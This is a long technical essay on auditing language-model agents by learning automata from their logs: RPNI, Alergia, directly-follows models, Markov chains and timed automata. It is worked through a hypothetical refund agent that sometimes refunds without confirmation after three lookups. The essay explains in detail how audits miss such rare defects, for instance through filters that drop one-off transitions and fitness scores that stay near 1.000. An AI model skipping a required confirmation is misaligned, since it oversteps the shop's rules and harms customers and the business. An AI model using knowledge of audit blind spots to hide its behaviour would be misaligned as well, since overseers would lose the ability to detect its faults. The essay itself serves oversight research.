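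The refund agent shows why. Consider a family of well-behaved agents that always ask. Agent 1 makes at most one lookup, agent 2 at most two, and so on, while agent ∞ may retry forever. A finite automaton describes each of them. Suppose some learner can identify every agent that has a finite limit.

1. Give the learner only sessions with one lookup. They could all come from agent 1, so the learner must eventually guess agent 1.
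2. Switch to sessions with two lookups. Everything so far could come from agent 2, so the learner must eventually guess agent 2.
3. Continue with three lookups, then four, and so on without end.

The whole stream contains every possible session of agent ∞, so it is a fair text for that agent. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this stream. A learner that can learn all the limited agents therefore cannot learn the unlimited one. Björklund and colleagues trace this form of the argument to Angluin and note that it implies that no class containing all finite languages and a single infinite one is learnable from text.

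The four-state model and the six-state model from k-tails describe agent ∞ and agent 3 respectively. The ten traces fit both models, so they don't show which agent produced them. More traces can prove that a given limit is too low, but not that a limit exists.

In theory, knowing a limit on the agent's number of states would avoid this problem. If the agent had at most 50 states, say, only finitely many languages would be possible, and a learner that always chose a smallest language containing everything seen so far would eventually be right. But an outsider rarely knows such a limit, and even with one would get no signal that the learning was complete. The theorem also assumes that every possible session eventually appears, which favors the auditor.

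A learner given both positive and negative examples can identify every regular language. It can go through all automata in order of size and choose the first that fits the examples. The examples eventually rule out every wrong automaton smaller than the right one, but this search takes far too long in practice.

### What a sufficient log would contain

RPNI achieves the same thing efficiently if the examples include a characteristic sample. A characteristic sample for a language and an algorithm is a finite set of labelled examples from which the algorithm returns a correct automaton. The algorithm must also return a correct automaton from any larger set of correctly labelled examples that includes the sample. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) explains that under this definition an adversary cannot confuse the learner by adding further correct examples.

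The theorem about RPNI, in the form that *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* gives, has three parts:

- RPNI always returns a DFA consistent with the examples, in polynomial time.
- If the examples include a characteristic sample, that DFA is the smallest one for the language.
- Every regular language has a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in the number of states of its smallest DFA.

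For the refund agent's action sequences, it is easy to work out the part of such a sample that keeps the three lookup nodes apart. L3 differs from L1 and L2 because REFUND can follow it directly. L2 differs from L1 because LOOKUP, REFUND can follow it. Three examples express this:

| Example | Label |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP, LOOKUP, LOOKUP, REFUND | positive |
| LOOKUP, LOOKUP, REFUND | negative |
| LOOKUP, REFUND | negative |

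With these examples in the sample, RPNI cannot merge any two of the three nodes, because each merge would make the automaton accept a negative example.

If such sessions occur at a rate of one per 8,000 requests, an auditor would need about 24,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the positive example. No log, however large, will contain the two negative examples, because they describe things the agent doesn't do.

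The auditor also cannot check whether a log contains a characteristic sample, since working one out requires the automaton the auditor is trying to find. *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* shows that this kind of learnability corresponds to teachability, in which a teacher who knows the answer chooses the examples. Customers asking for refunds do not choose their requests to teach the auditor the automaton. If the log lacks a characteristic sample, the theorem guarantees only that the inferred automaton is consistent with the log. This may partly explain why Soubki and Heinz (2023) found that RPNI did worse on a large benchmark of regular languages than the theory suggests.

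### Would more computing power help?

When a sample is poor, finding the smallest DFA that fits it can be computationally hard. Gold showed in 1978 that deciding whether a DFA with at most a given number of states fits a sample is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the smallest one unless P = NP. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1989 that it is also NP-hard to find a consistent DFA whose size is within any fixed polynomial of the smallest. These results don't contradict the theorem about RPNI, which guarantees the smallest DFA only when the sample is characteristic.

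An auditor may only need to predict whether the agent can produce a given sequence, which doesn't require an automaton. Kearns and Valiant showed, also in 1989, that this prediction can be as hard as breaking cryptosystems that experts widely believe to be secure. Their result assumes those cryptosystems are secure, but it applies to any efficient prediction method, including neural networks.

All of these are worst-case results, and I would not expect them to decide many audits.

 

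Brute force can handle a machine as small as the refund agent's, and Lang and colleagues stress that learning DFAs seems much easier on average than in the worst case. The limit is the data, because even with unlimited computing power, the smallest automaton consistent with a log of only positive examples is a single state that accepts everything.

### Why agent logs have no negative examples

*Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking* (Jeppu, Melham and Kroening, 2021) defines a negative trace as one that corresponds to no possible execution of the system. A log records executions, so it cannot contain a negative trace. Even a failed session, or one in which the agent pays a fraudster, is a positive example because it was executed. Jeppu and colleagues make up for the lack of negative traces by checking the learned model against the system's source code.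 An outsider doesn't have the source code and has to find a substitute for this check.

The shop's rule forbids refunds without a question and a yes, but it describes what the agent should do, so a refund that breaks it isn't necessarily a correct negative example. The agent never makes an unconfirmed refund after one or two lookups, so the two negatives in the table above are correct. It does make one after three lookups, which the rule also forbids, so entering that refund as a negative example would be an error.

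Using the rule this way also makes the audit circular. If the auditor enters all three violations as negatives and the log lacks the rare session, RPNI must return an automaton without the defect, even if the agent has it. If the log does contain the session, the same sequence is labelled both positive and negative, and no automaton fits. This conflict exposes the violation, but a simple text search of the log would have found it too.

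**Limits in the harness.** If the harness blocks every refund call that lacks a recorded yes, then the sequence LOOKUP, REFUND is impossible and makes a sound negative example. The developer would have to disclose the block, and the auditor would have to trust that it works. An instruction in the prompt is weaker, because a language model can fail to follow it.

**Absence from the log.** An auditor who treats everything unrecorded as impossible cannot generalize and is left with the prefix tree. A more careful auditor counts how many times the agent could have taken an action but didn't. In 8,000 requests with independent sessions, the agent has 8,000 chances to refund straight after the first lookup. If it never does, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.04%. The same log contains only about 20 third lookups. If no fourth lookup follows any of them, the rate of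 fourth lookups could still be as high as 14%. This evidence is weakest in rarely visited states, which is where the refund agent's defect is.

**Determinism.** The best substitute is available only if the log records inputs as well as actions. If the agent is deterministic, each observed output rules out every other output for the same history, so the log supplies its own negatives. One trace is then enough to separate all three error states:

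| Input | *request* | *error* | *error* | *error* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | LOOKUP | LOOKUP | LOOKUP | REFUND |

The trace passes through q1, q2 and q3, which are three, two and one errors away from the refund. A learner for Mealy machines rejects any merge among these states because it would require two different outputs for the same input. Inferring the full automaton requires more traces. For instance, a trace in which a customer repeats the *request* during a lookup and gets no response shows that q1 differs from the start state.

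The auditor still has to wait for the rare session, but no longer needs anybody to say what the agent cannot do. However, this approach assumes that the agent is deterministic. If the language model occasionally asks an unnecessary question where it would normally retry, a strict learner treats that single deviation as proof of a separate state. It then rejects correct merges, and the automaton ends up with many states that reflect only chance deviations. Alergia avoids this by comparing frequencies, but it needs many visits to a state before it treats a difference as significant.

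## Merging by frequency and checking the result

The frequencies in an agent log can partly replace the negative examples it lacks. In *FlexFringe*, which describes their open-source learning program, Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022) explain that most applications of state merging learn probabilistic automata for this reason.

In the ten refund sessions behind the four-state model, for example, ten of the 15 lookups led to ASK and five to another LOOKUP. If we give these transitions probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the model predicts four or more lookups in one session out of 27. Suppose the auditor collects another 300 sessions under the same conditions and never sees a fourth lookup. The model predicts about eleven such sessions, and if it were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 80,000. The auditor can therefore conclude that the loop is almost certainly wrong, without anyone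 having to label a session as impossible. But if a fourth lookup happened only once in 10,000 sessions, it would probably also be missing from those 300.

### Probabilistic automata and Markov chains

A probabilistic deterministic automaton has states, an alphabet, a start state and a transition function, like a DFA. Two functions take the place of the accepting states. S(q, a) is the probability that symbol a comes next in state q, and F(q) is the probability that the trace ends there. For every state q,

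F(q) + Σₐ S(q, a) = 1

The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path. In the four-state model, the trace LOOKUP, ASK, REFUND has probability 1 × 2/3 × 1 × 1 = 2/3, whereas six of the ten recorded sessions followed this trace.

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2011) uses labelled Markov chains, which have an initial distribution over states, a probability for each move between states, and a label on each state. An observer sees only the labels. The chain is deterministic if it has a single start state and no state has two possible successors with the same label, so the labels seen so far determine the current state. Probabilistic automata and labelled chains can describe the same behaviour, but moving the symbols from transitions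 to states can multiply the number of states by the size of the alphabet.

### Alergia

Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, starts from the prefix tree with a count on every edge. To decide whether two nodes are the same state, it compares how often each symbol follows them. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of visits to the two nodes, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers of times the symbol came next. The nodes pass if

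|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The right-hand side adds two margins, one for each node. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. With α = 0.05, each frequency has at least a 95% chance of lying within its margin of the true probability. The nodes fail the test only if the ranges around their two frequencies don't overlap. They have to pass for every symbol and for the end of the trace, and so do the nodes that follow them.

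At α = 0.05 the square root is 1.358, which gives these limits when both nodes have the same number of visits:

| Visits to each node | Frequencies still merge if they differ by less than |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.607 |
| 200 | 0.192 |
| 2,000 | 0.061 |
| 20,000 | 0.019 |

With 20 visits to each state, Alergia would merge a state in which the agent asks for confirmation 80% of the time with one in which it asks 20% of the time. With 2,000 visits each, it would keep states with rates of 50% and 57% separate. The test limits the risk of keeping identical states apart, but not the risk of merging different ones, which is the mistake that hides the refund agent's defect.

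With seven or fewer visits to each node, the limit is above 1 and no difference in frequency can prevent a merge. In the ten-session log, L1 has ten visits and L2 has four, which gives a limit of 1.11, so Alergia merges them whatever their frequencies. It would even merge L1 with the start state, where the frequencies differ by 0.60 and the limit is 0.86, unless the nodes have labels that prevent it. The 57-state model in *ATLAS* had about seven steps per state, so at this α the test could have rejected few of the merges that produced it.

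Merging doesn't improve the evidence either. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which presents a widely applicable version of state merging for the AALpy library, explains that Alergia takes its counts from the original prefix tree rather than the partly merged model. Alergia does this because samples pooled after passing a test are no longer independent, and the next test assumes independence.

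In the log of 8,000 requests, which contains one unconfirmed refund, a REFUND follows 5% of third lookups and no second lookups. With 20 visits to L3 and 400 to L2, the limit on the difference is 0.37, so the nodes merge. At these rates the auditor would need about 440,000 requests before Alergia kept them apart. If the log records inputs as well as outputs, the auditor can use a variant, IOAlergia, which compares the responses to each input separately. The response to an *error* is always LOOKUP in q2 and always REFUND in q3, so three sessions with the defect, or about 24,000 requests, are enough to separate the states. A strict Mealy learner would need only one such session.

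### The guarantee in the limit

Frequencies change what is learnable in principle. Gold's theorem allows the examples to arrive in any order and proportion, whereas Alergia assumes that a fixed random process produces them. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) proposes a class of algorithms that identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic automaton behind such a sample.

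Mao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a modified Alergia. With probability 1, the learned structure is correct from some sample size onwards, apart from joining states with identical futures. Their test compares the probabilities of whole continuations, and two nodes pass if no continuation differs by as much as I(n₁) + I(n₂), where

I(n) = √(6α ln(n) / n)

Here α is a different parameter, and the proof requires it to exceed 1. With α close to 1 and 2,000 visits to each node, the limit is about 0.30, five times looser than before. On the refund agent, the continuation that best separates L1 from L2 is LOOKUP, REFUND, which has probability 0 after the first lookup and 1/400 after the second. The auditor would need roughly 500 million requests to separate them by this test. Because the theoretical setting of α can work poorly on finite samples, Mao and colleagues try several values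 in practice and choose the one that best balances fit and model size. This is sensible for prediction, but capturing a rare defect barely improves the fit.

The theorem also needs assumptions that a deployed agent can easily break:

- The runs are independent. Database outages affect many refund sessions at once.
- The source is a deterministic chain. If the developer sends half the customers to a new language model, the recorded actions may not reveal which one is answering.
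- The length of each observation doesn't depend on the behaviour. A refund session normally ends because the refund went through.

An auditor can easily fix the last problem by continuing to record an "ended" symbol after the session is over and cutting the traces at random lengths. For a source that isn't deterministic, Mao and colleagues have a weaker theorem, which is that the learned model still converges on the right probability for any property with a time limit, such as "an unconfirmed refund within ten steps". The auditor can't tell from either theorem when the log is large enough.

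### Merging by last action

Cho and colleagues use no statistical test. They merge states by last action, which gives a directly-follows model. This model has an arrow from action a to action b if b ever came immediately after a. Such models are standard in process mining, the field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs.

They built one for each of their twelve collections, which contain 184 to 8,337 traces. The agents in them write code, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or serve customers. Each model used 80% of the traces, and Cho and colleagues measured replay fitness, the share of a trace's symbols that a model can follow before it gets stuck, on the rest. The average was at least 0.997 on every collection, with 7 to 43 states per model and construction times of about a tenth of a second or less. Six of the collections show the range:

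| Collection | Traces | Alphabet | Last-action states | Alergia states | RPNI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (web) | 500 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 476 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (service) | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phones) | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 |
| WebArena (web) | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 149 | 382 |

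The state count is the number of symbols in the alphabet plus one by construction, whatever the agent does, so it does not support Cho and colleagues' conclusion that agents "admit compact structural abstractions". If the auditor divided every tool symbol into two, the model would nearly double in size without any change in the agent. The count is also identical across random splits of the data, but the same rule guarantees this as long as every symbol appears in the training part.

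The comparison with RPNI is not very informative without negative examples. Alergia is a fairer comparison, and its replay fitness was about as high. It often produced the same number of states on the small collections, but this isn't independent confirmation. Cho and colleagues ran Alergia in a form where each state carries one symbol, and they put a shared start symbol before every trace. In that form, it can't produce fewer states than the number of symbols in the alphabet plus one. Where the counts agree, Alergia reached this minimum by making every merge that the labels allowed.

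Alergia kept more states on larger collections, and Cho and colleagues attribute this to a test that becomes too conservative as data grows. That may be right when the differences it detects are too small to matter. But a test should also find more real differences with more data, so some of the extra states could represent memory beyond the last action.

Cho and colleagues also call the automaton "provably minimal" in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. The full paper proves the state count, which is a different claim from minimality. If two tool calls are only ever followed by a tool result, their states have identical futures, and by the Myhill-Nerode argument a minimal machine would merge them.

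### What the predictions show

Cho and colleagues also used the models to predict an agent's next action. On five collections, knowing the current state reduced the average uncertainty from 2.44 bits to 0.93. The state is just the last action, so a bigram table, which records how often each action follows another, would achieve the same result. In their comparison, the two agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve collections.

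Showing gpt-4.1-mini the automaton as a diagram did not help it predict the next step on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, and may have made its predictions worse. It was right 65.1% of the time with a short list of likely continuations, and 52.2% of the time with the state, transitions and full graph. A rival method that supplies typical workflows from successful runs scored 52.9%. On SWE-smith, the automaton reportedly predicts all 5,500 steps correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the other results there. The same kind of model leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty per step, and a neural network scored 85.8%.

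The best-known figure in the paper is an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting failure on the telecom tasks. The other collections range from 0.70 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50. The model fits failed runs as easily as successful ones, so high fitness isn't a sign of good behaviour.

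The classifier that scored 0.94 used much more than the automaton. Its inputs included the number of visits, message length and error rate for each state, as well as several measures of how surprising the sequence was. Compared with classifiers given only the sequence of symbols, adding the states and message data raised the AUROC on SWE-agent from 0.793 to 0.813. On telecom, a small neural network reached 0.962 without them and 0.969 with them. The gain was larger elsewhere, up to nine points on the retail tasks with one type of network. Grouping the data by state is evidently useful, but that doesn't mean the automaton's states are the agent's own. Verwer and Hammerschmidt found that smaller, more convoluted automata detected anomalies in software logs better, although they were harder to interpret.

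### One structure for four language models?

The τ²-Bench collections contain runs by four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the four models' pooled traces, and it replayed each model's held-out traces with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes behaviour more than the language model does.

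Pooling makes the result nearly inevitable because the automaton contains almost every pair of neighbouring actions that any of the four models produced in training. It will therefore fit all four even if they behave quite differently. For example, two models with no transitions in common could both score 1.000 on their pooled automaton.

The paper's appendix has better evidence. An automaton built from one model's traces replayed another model's traces with an average fitness of 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. The separate automata also shared 80–92% of their transitions. This shows considerable common structure, but some of it follows trivially from the harness, since a tool result has to come after a tool call whichever model made it.

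Whether the harness matters more than the language model is still open. Testing that would require changing the harness while keeping the language model and the tasks fixed. Replaying traces from one collection on the automaton of another gave a fitness of 0.51 at most, but the tools, tasks and alphabets all changed together. The remaining differences between language models matter to an auditor anyway. If one language model sometimes skips the confirmation and three never do, they can deserve different verdicts even if they share most of their transitions.

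### How the defect disappears

To see what happens when the clean-up step filters out one-off transitions, we can add a single trace, LOOKUP, LOOKUP, LOOKUP, REFUND, to the ten earlier ones. These are the pairs in the eleven sessions:

| Transition | Count | After the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| start → LOOKUP | 11 | kept |
| LOOKUP → LOOKUP | 7 | kept |
| LOOKUP → ASK | 10 | kept |
| ASK → REFUND | 10 | kept |
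| LOOKUP → REFUND | 1 | dropped |

The filter removes the unconfirmed refund because LOOKUP has two other ways out, and the agent in the model always asks.

Deleting the session barely lowers replay fitness. The model follows three of the session's four symbols, which gives that session a fitness of 0.75, and the average over all eleven sessions is 0.977. In a log of 8,000 sessions with one unconfirmed refund, the average would be 0.99997, which rounds to 1.000 in a table with three decimals.

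Cho and colleagues prove that their method finds the complete directly-follows model after enough independent traces. If the model has r transitions and each appears in a trace with probability at least p, then

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

traces are enough with probability 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that gives 693 traces. The refund agent has five transitions and p = 1/8,000, which gives about 37,000. An auditor doesn't know p, however, because it is the frequency of the rarest thing the agent does. The proof also counts a transition as found once it has appeared, although the filter may delete a transition that has appeared only once.

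An auditor should turn the filter off, or at least read every trace that produced a deleted transition. One-off events are often noise, but there are usually few enough to check by hand.

### Replaying held-out and shuffled traces

Holding back part of the log is still useful if the auditor checks individual traces as well as the average. If the one session with the defect is in the held-out part, the model stops at REFUND and the trace goes on a short list of failures. If it is in the training part, the filter may have deleted it, so the auditor should replay the training traces too. Splitting the log by date is better than splitting it at random, because a random split puts sessions from the same outage into both parts and so overstates how well the model handles new conditions.

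A model can achieve high fitness by accepting too many traces, and a single state that accepts everything scores 1.000. Fitness is therefore usually paired with precision, which Cho and colleagues measure as the share of invalid traces that a model rejects. They used random sequences and shuffled versions of real traces as the invalid ones. Their models rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces, while RPNI accepted 75% of the shuffled traces from WebArena.

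This test is easy to pass when traces are long. An average SWE-agent run has 87 steps, and shuffling it will almost certainly put two actions next to each other that never occur together. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Cho and colleagues' models rejected 77–100% of traces with one symbol replaced and 61–98% of those with one symbol deleted, depending on the collection.

The four-state refund model passes the shuffling test because it rejects all five other orders of LOOKUP, ASK, REFUND. But it also accepts a session with 400 lookups. Shuffling can't expose a wrong retry limit because it never changes the number of lookups in a trace. Inserting extra lookups would show that the model allows them, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the agent does.

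### Does the last action carry enough memory?

A directly-follows model has first-order memory, meaning that only the last action affects the next. In a second-order model the last two do. Cho and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty about the next symbol remains, in bits, when one knows the last one, two or three:

| Collection | One symbol | Two symbols | Three symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
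| SWE-smith | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

On SWE-agent, the second symbol removes a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, so the agent's behaviour depends on something its 25-state model doesn't retain. The rise in the Mind2Web row must be an estimation error, because extra information can't increase the true uncertainty on average.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) turns this comparison into a formal test as part of TraceToChain, a program that fits Markov chains to agent traces. The test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter:

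ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first- and second-order chains, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative result means first-order memory isn't enough.

For the 8,000 refund requests, ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ is about 3.0, and nearly all of it comes from the single unconfirmed refund. The test therefore selects the second-order chain only if that chain has at most three extra parameters. A full table for every pair of actions has many more, so the test would select the first-order chain. The second-order chain couldn't locate the defect anyway, because the last two actions are LOOKUP, LOOKUP after both the second and the third lookup. An auditor who suspects a retry counter has to compare longer histories directly.

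### Goodness of fit

TraceToChain adds two final states to the chain, success and failure, which a run never leaves. Such a chain is called absorbing. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between the other states and R the probabilities of going from each of them straight to success. The chance of success within d steps is

R(d) = eᵀ(I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹R

where e selects the start state and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix contains the expected number of visits to each state, so the formula combines how often a run reaches a state with how likely it is to succeed from there.

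The program groups similar steps into states and counts the transitions between them to build a chain. To be accepted as a good fit, the chain must pass both the AIC test and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how many steps successful runs took in the log with how many the chain predicts.

The paper's most useful result is that both tests are needed, because a chain can reproduce the lengths of runs without reproducing the order of events in them. The combined test accepted all 30 artificial logs from first-order chains. On 15 logs from second-order chains, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected none and the AIC test rejected all.

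*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also reports a held-out test on seven collections modelled on known agent frameworks, with 200 traces for fitting and 200 for testing. The predicted and observed success curves never differed by more than 0.053. But the traces came from absorbing Markov chains with some added noise, so the experiment shows that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one, not that real agents behave like Markov chains. The paper acknowledges this limit and leaves raw trajectories from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and τ-bench for later work.

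On the refund agent, both the strength and the weakness of such a chain are easy to see. Suppose every customer confirms when asked, and count an unconfirmed refund as the failure state. Among 8,420 lookups, 420 led to another lookup and one led to failure. Using these frequencies directly, the chance that a session ends in an unconfirmed refund is

(1/8,420) / (1 − 420/8,420) = 1/8,000

which is exactly the observed rate. The predicted lengths of successful sessions are also almost identical to the real ones, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has nothing to object to. Yet in this chain 95% of the unconfirmed refunds come after the first lookup, where the real agent never makes one.

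TraceToChain would also add one to every count, so that no transition has probability zero. This doubles the defect's estimated rate if it was seen once and gives it a small rate even if it never occurred. With one sighting, the program's 95% uncertainty interval for an unconfirmed refund runs from about 1 in 35,000 lookups to 1 in 1,500. An auditor could report that range if the sessions are independent, and should use the recorded trace to locate the defect, since it shows three lookups before the refund.

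## What timestamps add

The models so far keep the order of events and discard the timestamps, but an agent's next step can depend on how long something took. A harness may time out a slow tool call, wait longer before each retry, or close a session after ten idle minutes. Two histories with the same events in the same order can therefore lead to different behaviour. *The Observational Power of Clocks* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Henzinger, 1994) distinguishes an untimed observer, who can't measure the time between events, from a clock observer, who measures it with finite precision. An auditor whose log has timestamps in whole seconds is a clock observer.

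Timestamps can reveal memory that the order of events does not. For example, the refund agent's first and second retries look identical in a log without timestamps. If the harness waited one second before the first retry and two seconds before the second, the log of 8,000 requests would contain 400 one-second waits and 20 two-second waits. The auditor would then know that the harness counts errors, even if no session in the log had a third error.

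### Clocks, guards and resets

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks, which are variables that start at zero and increase as time passes. *Learning One-Clock Timed Automata* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines the version with a single clock. Each transition has a source state, a symbol, a target state, a guard and a reset flag. The guard is an interval such as [0, 30), and the automaton can take the transition only while the clock's value is in that interval. The reset flag determines whether the transition sets the clock back to zero. The automaton is deterministic if no two transitions with the same source state and symbol have overlapping guards.

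A real-time automaton resets its only clock at every transition, so a guard can limit only the delay since the previous event, which is enough to model a tool timeout. The reset also keeps states well defined. *Learning Alternating Real-Time Automata* (2026) gives a Myhill-Nerode-style theorem that each language of this kind has a unique smallest deterministic real-time automaton. A task scheduled for midnight depends on the time of day, which this clock doesn't measure, so the auditor would have to add the hour to the alphabet.

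### A split at 30 seconds

Suppose the developer changes how the refund agent handles failed lookups. If the database returns an error promptly, the agent retries at once. If the database hasn't answered after 30 seconds, the harness stops waiting and the agent asks the customer to confirm, without having learned whether the order is eligible. A yes then brings a refund on an order that nobody has checked. The log records both failures as "lookup failed", so both become *error*. (If the text differed, two symbols would do and the auditor wouldn't need a clock.)

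| Delay from LOOKUP to *error* | Cases | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 30 | LOOKUP |
| 30 seconds | 10 | ASK |

An untimed probabilistic model merges the two cases into one state, where the agent retries with probability 3/4 and asks with probability 1/4. The auditor would report that the agent skips the eligibility check at random.

Verwer (2010), in *Efficient Identification of Timed Automata*, developed two algorithms that can find the difference. RTI, short for real-time identification, needs positive and negative examples, while RTI+ needs only positive ones. RTI+ works as follows:

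1. Build a prefix tree from the log, ignoring the delays. Every transition starts with a guard that covers the whole range of delays. (A tree that distinguished exact delays would have almost one branch per trace.)
2. Mark the start state as settled.
3. Among the transitions from a settled state to an unsettled one, choose the one that the most traces use.
4. Try splitting it at each possible delay t. Traces with a delay of at most t go to one new state and the others to another, and the program rebuilds the tree behind each.
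5. If the best split has a p-value below 0.05, keep it. Otherwise, try merging the unsettled state with each settled one, and keep the best merge if its p-value is above 0.05. If neither works, mark the state as settled.
6. Return to step 3 until every state is settled.

The p-value can come from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the log is under the model before the split and after it. Counting only the next action, the 40 cases above have these likelihoods:

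before: (3/4)³⁰ · (1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

after: 1

Minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about 45. With one extra parameter, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so RTI+ splits the transition. In the new model, the agent always retries after a quick failure and always asks after a slow one.

Any boundary from 2 seconds to just below 30 seconds separates the two groups. When several boundaries score equally, RTI takes the lowest, so that later steps have as much data as possible for correcting it. The auditor should therefore report only that the change happens between 2 and 30 seconds. The unit of time also matters because, as *Anomaly Detection in a Digital Video Broadcasting System Using Timed Automata* (2017) points out, RTI+ reads only whole-number delays. If the auditor rounded the delays down to whole minutes, both kinds of failure would have a delay of 0.

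Verwer's program also skips states with fewer than ten visits, so timestamps would not help it find a defect that occurs once in 8,000 sessions.

One alternative to splitting is *Timed k-Tail* (2017), a version of k-tails in which each merged transition accumulates the guards of the originals. An auditor could also insert a *tick* symbol for every second and use an untimed learner, but a 30-second timeout then takes about 30 states, and RTI clearly outperformed this method in Verwer's experiments. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) uses splitting in state merging to learn guards over values other than time, which could suit an agent that asks for confirmation only above a certain amount.

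### One clock or several

A timed automaton needs two clocks to model an agent that closes a session after ten idle minutes and cancels a request after 24 hours, because each new message resets the first clock but not the second. The second clock makes learning much harder. Verwer, de Weerdt and Witteveen (2011), in *The efficiency of identifying timed automata and the power of clocks*, proved that a learner can identify deterministic one-clock automata efficiently (with polynomial time and data) in the limit from labelled data. They also proved that this is impossible for deterministic timed automata in general, even with only two clocks.

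The difficulty is that the traces that distinguish two automata can be very long. An agent might have to check on a job at least once a second and give up after 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. Its automaton is tiny, because 2²⁰ takes only 21 binary digits to write. But the shortest trace in which the agent gives up contains about a million checks. Verwer's proof uses automata of this kind. With only one clock, any two different automata disagree on some trace of polynomial length.

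Even for real-time automata, which have only one clock, finding guards that fit a labelled log is NP-complete when the learner already knows the states and transitions. RTI avoids this problem by choosing splits heuristically, and it still converges efficiently. Verwer argues that RTI+ converges to the correct model with probability 1 as the log grows, but gives no bound on how much data that takes.

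### Choosing when inputs arrive

When an automaton has clocks, an active learner such as L* must also choose when to send each input, and it usually can't observe when a clock resets. An and colleagues give an algorithm that needs polynomial effort if the teacher reveals the resets, but effort exponential in the size of the automaton if the learner has to guess them. They consider a teacher that reveals resets realistic when source code is available, which it isn't in most outside audits.

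The resets also affect what the auditor can report, since two automata can reset their clocks at different points and still accept the same traces. *A Myhill-Nerode Characterization and Active Learning for One-Clock Timed Automata* (Doveri, Ganty and Srivathsan, 2026) defines a canonical one-clock automaton that removes this ambiguity. Once the resets are known, its method needs to consider only delays that are multiples of half a time unit. Models with several clocks can differ a lot. For one example in *Learning Deterministic Multi-Clock Timed Automata* (2024), one learner produced a model with 8 states and 2 clocks, and another produced a model with 25 states and 7 clocks.

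Timers are easier to learn than clocks. A timer starts at a whole number, counts down and causes a visible output at zero. *Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Bruyère, Garhewal and colleagues, 2024) adds a "wait query" to the standard queries. The learner waits after a chosen sequence of inputs and finds out which earlier step started each timer and at what value. It identifies that step by slightly changing when the inputs arrive. With the refund agent, if delaying the *request* by five seconds also delays the question to the customer by five seconds, the *request* started the timer. If delaying a second message from the customer doesn't change when the question comes, that message had no effect on the question's timing.

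To learn an 11-state model of the internet protocol TCP, Bruyère and colleagues' program needed 123 wait queries, 366 output queries and 8 equivalence queries. A learner for general timed automata had used 11,300 membership queries and 15 equivalence queries, although they warn that such counts are hard to compare. They checked each hypothesis against the known model, which an auditor doesn't have. The method also requires that the learner can avoid ties, such as two timers running out at the same moment.

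The experiment on the refund agent works only if the database doesn't respond for 30 seconds. A tester playing the customer can find out when a session expires by delaying a message, but can't delay the lookup. The shop could delay the database's responses by putting a small program between it and the harness. Wait queries also take a long time. At 30 seconds each, 123 of them take about an hour, and for a 24-hour expiry they take four months unless the auditor can run sessions in parallel.

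### Delays with other causes

None of these studies includes a timed automaton learned from a language-model agent's logs. Verwer used artificial data and sensor readings from trucks, and Bruyère and colleagues used models of protocols and devices. Cho and colleagues used agent logs, as did Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, but neither group's models have clocks. How well RTI+ would work on agent logs is therefore unknown, and there are several reasons to expect trouble.

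Much of an agent's delay comes from the language model and varies with server load, reasoning length and the network. If the log contains only actions, a quick database error followed by 30 seconds of slow generation looks like a timeout. Load usually spreads delays out and changes with the hour, whereas a timeout in the harness produces a narrow peak at one value, often a round one. The auditor can also check a step that doesn't involve the database, such as the delay from *yes* to REFUND. If that delay grew in the same hour, load is the likelier explanation. The effect of reasoning length is harder to separate because it can depend on the action the model is about to take. A guard should therefore use only the delay before the tool result arrived.

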